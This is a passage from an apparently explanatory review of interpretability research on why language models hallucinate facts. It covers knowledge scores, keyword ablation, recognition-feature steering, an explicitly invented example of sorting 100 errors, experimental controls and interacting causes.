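If the model says yes with a probability of 90% for the right person and 60% for the other, the odds are 9 and 1.5, and the score is 0.86. They averaged the scores over the decisive facts and sorted the errors as follows:

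| Knowledge score | Wrong in six repeats | Label | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Any number | Wrong knowledge | 5% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Any number | Missing knowledge | 43% |
| Above 0.75 | 5 or 6 | Distraction by the prompt | 35% |
| Above 0.75 | 2 to 4 | Unstable answer | 15% |
| No clear result | | Unclassified | 2% |

These shares depend on how the researchers test for knowledge. According to an earlier version of the check, the model had the relevant knowledge for 453 errors. Under the new score, 66 of those errors (15%) counted as missing knowledge.

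Tong and colleagues also removed possible competitors by replacing a keyword, such as the name of the record label, with an average of the model's word vectors. This changed the model's preference about as much when its original answer was right as when it was wrong, so a large change doesn't identify an error. They expected that removing a misleading keyword would make the model favor the right answer, while removing a helpful one would leave it with no clear preference.

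To test this, the researchers removed an influential keyword, measured the effect of also removing each of the others, and trained a classifier on the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.91 on questions where the earlier check showed the model knew the facts, and 0.79 on all questions. This fits the prediction that removing a competitor reveals the right answer only if the model has encoded it. But the scientist questions offer only two answers, so weakening one necessarily helps the other.

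The labels are assigned without using the keyword results. Tong and colleagues say that the mechanisms can overlap and that the labels don't identify causes. A more direct test would count how often removing the keyword corrects errors under each label.

### Sorting 100 invented errors

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that researchers collect 100 wrong answers from long replies and apply the five tests in order:

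1. They ask each question alone. The model gets 30 right, so they attribute these errors to the earlier text, leaving 70.
2. They ask the remaining questions within a suitable passage. The model gets 30 right, which shows that it has encoded those facts, and 40 wrong.
3. They change the recognition features. Weakening "known" turns 15 of the 40 into refusals, so these are familiar-name errors, and the other 25 count as plain ignorance. Strengthening "known" corrects 5 of the 30 encoded facts, which count as blocked recall.
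4. They remove the suspected competitor in the remaining 25 cases. This corrects 15 and leaves 10.
5. They correct the earlier text. This fixes the 30 errors from the first step but none of the last 10, which remain unexplained.

Suppose that 20 of the 30 errors from the first step would also have passed two other tests. In one of them, the earlier text might have wrongly described the Stone Roses as the first stars of the Boardwalk club, leading the model to name them later instead of Oasis. Correcting the earlier sentence would produce "Oasis", and so would removing the Stone Roses from the model's internal activity. Weakening the features that mark the club as known would instead make the model decline to answer.

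The researchers' conclusions then depend on which test they apply first:

| First test | Plain ignorance | Recognition | Competitor | Earlier text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 25 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Competitor | 25 | 20 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Recognition | 25 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The same 20 errors are counted in a different column in each row. As a result, earlier text looks like the most common cause in the first row and the least common in the other two. Because only the classification changes, the researchers should report the 20 errors as a separate group.

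The last row also shows why a refusal is weak evidence of mistaken recognition. In the 20 shared cases, the model was right to treat the club as known, because it had encoded the answer. Weakening the feature prevented the error only because it stopped the model from answering.

### Controls

When researchers select answers because they are wrong, some are likely to improve by chance on a second attempt. In Tong and colleagues' unstable group, the original prompt produced the error in only two to four of six repeats. Any test therefore needs to run the unchanged prompt as often as the changed one, for comparison.

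Tests of whether earlier text causes errors also need to measure the error rate after accurate text, because some errors would occur anyway. When Simhi and colleagues tested models on known facts from Natural Questions, Gemma 2 9B's error rate was 23.5% after three false examples and 8.2% with the factual prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 15.7% and 11.9%. The false text therefore seems to explain most of Gemma's errors but only about a quarter of Llama's, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

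Changing random features by the same amount shows whether a result comes from the features under study or from disturbing the model in general. For steering, the added vectors should have the same length and be added at the same layer, as in Ferrando and colleagues' comparison with ten random features. For ablation, the random features should also be about as active on the prompt as the ones under study, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

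A detector can perform well even when the text it removes from the prompt is chosen at random. When Tong and colleagues tested their Llama detector on new subjects, its AUC was 0.93 when it removed chosen keywords and 0.88 when it removed random stretches of the prompt. Some of the random stretches also influenced the answer, and the detector used other information that didn't depend on removing text.

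These tests need to control for popularity because famous subjects produce a different mix of errors from obscure ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, association-based errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. A feature that responded only to fame would therefore appear to distinguish association-based errors from others. Comparing subjects with similar Wikipedia traffic would reduce the problem, but recognition probably depends partly on popularity, so exact matching may be impossible.

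Researchers also have to check that an intervention preserves correct answers. Vicentino's ablation of recognition features would have failed this check, because it eliminated the few correct answers about known entities. Yu and colleagues measured both corrected and preserved answers when they trained Llama 2 to strengthen right answers in its MLPs and weaken wrong ones in its attention layers. On Natural Questions, the model then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded questions it had previously got wrong and kept 95.5% of its right answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 41.8% and 82.3%. Because both methods taught the models the right answers, the improvement doesn't show which stage had originally failed.

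Finally, researchers should test a feature on different cases from the ones they used to find it. With thousands of features to choose from, some will separate any small set of right and wrong answers by chance. Ferrando and colleagues used half of their entities to find features, 10% for validation, which included choosing the steering strength, and the other 40% for testing. New kinds of subject provide a harder test. Tong and colleagues trained their detector on scientists, then applied it unchanged to athletes, musicians and buildings.

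### Causes that act in sequence

A single error may depend on several mechanisms. Suppose a user asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model recognises the club, so it doesn't decline to answer. "The Stone Roses" then outscores "Oasis", and the model names the wrong band. When the user asks for details, it invents a date and a list of songs that fit its first answer.

Recognition explains why the model answered, competition explains why it named the Stone Roses, and the earlier answer explains the invented details, so none of them alone accounts for the whole hallucination. This sequence can also occur when the model lacks the fact. Claude may have answered the question about Karpathy's papers because it recognized his name, and a strong association with a famous paper could then have determined which title it gave.

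The stages can also affect each other. Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that weak recognition reduces later heads' attention to a name, which could make it easier for a competing concept to produce the answer. But no study described here has followed one error through all three stages, from recognition to the text that justifies the error.

Other causes may substitute for each other. If either of two associations is enough on its own to make the model choose Clapton over Stewart, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Some of the ten unexplained errors in the invented example could have causes like these.

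Tong and colleagues looked for such interactions by removing keywords in every combination. In wrong answers, 9% of keyword pairs were redundant, about the same as in right answers. Pairs that favoured opposite answers were more common in wrong answers (19% against 14%). Around 30% of the interaction effects involved three or more keywords, so testing every pair would miss some of them.

The same approach could replace the sequential sorting of errors. Three interventions (weakening recognition, removing the competitor and correcting the earlier text) give eight combinations, including the unchanged prompt. If each intervention prevents an error on its own, all three mechanisms were necessary for that error. If an error is prevented only by both removing the competitor and correcting the text, either mechanism was enough to sustain it without the other. Testing 100 errors with ten repeats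 per combination would take 8,000 runs, but identifying the right competitor and recognition features for every question would be harder.
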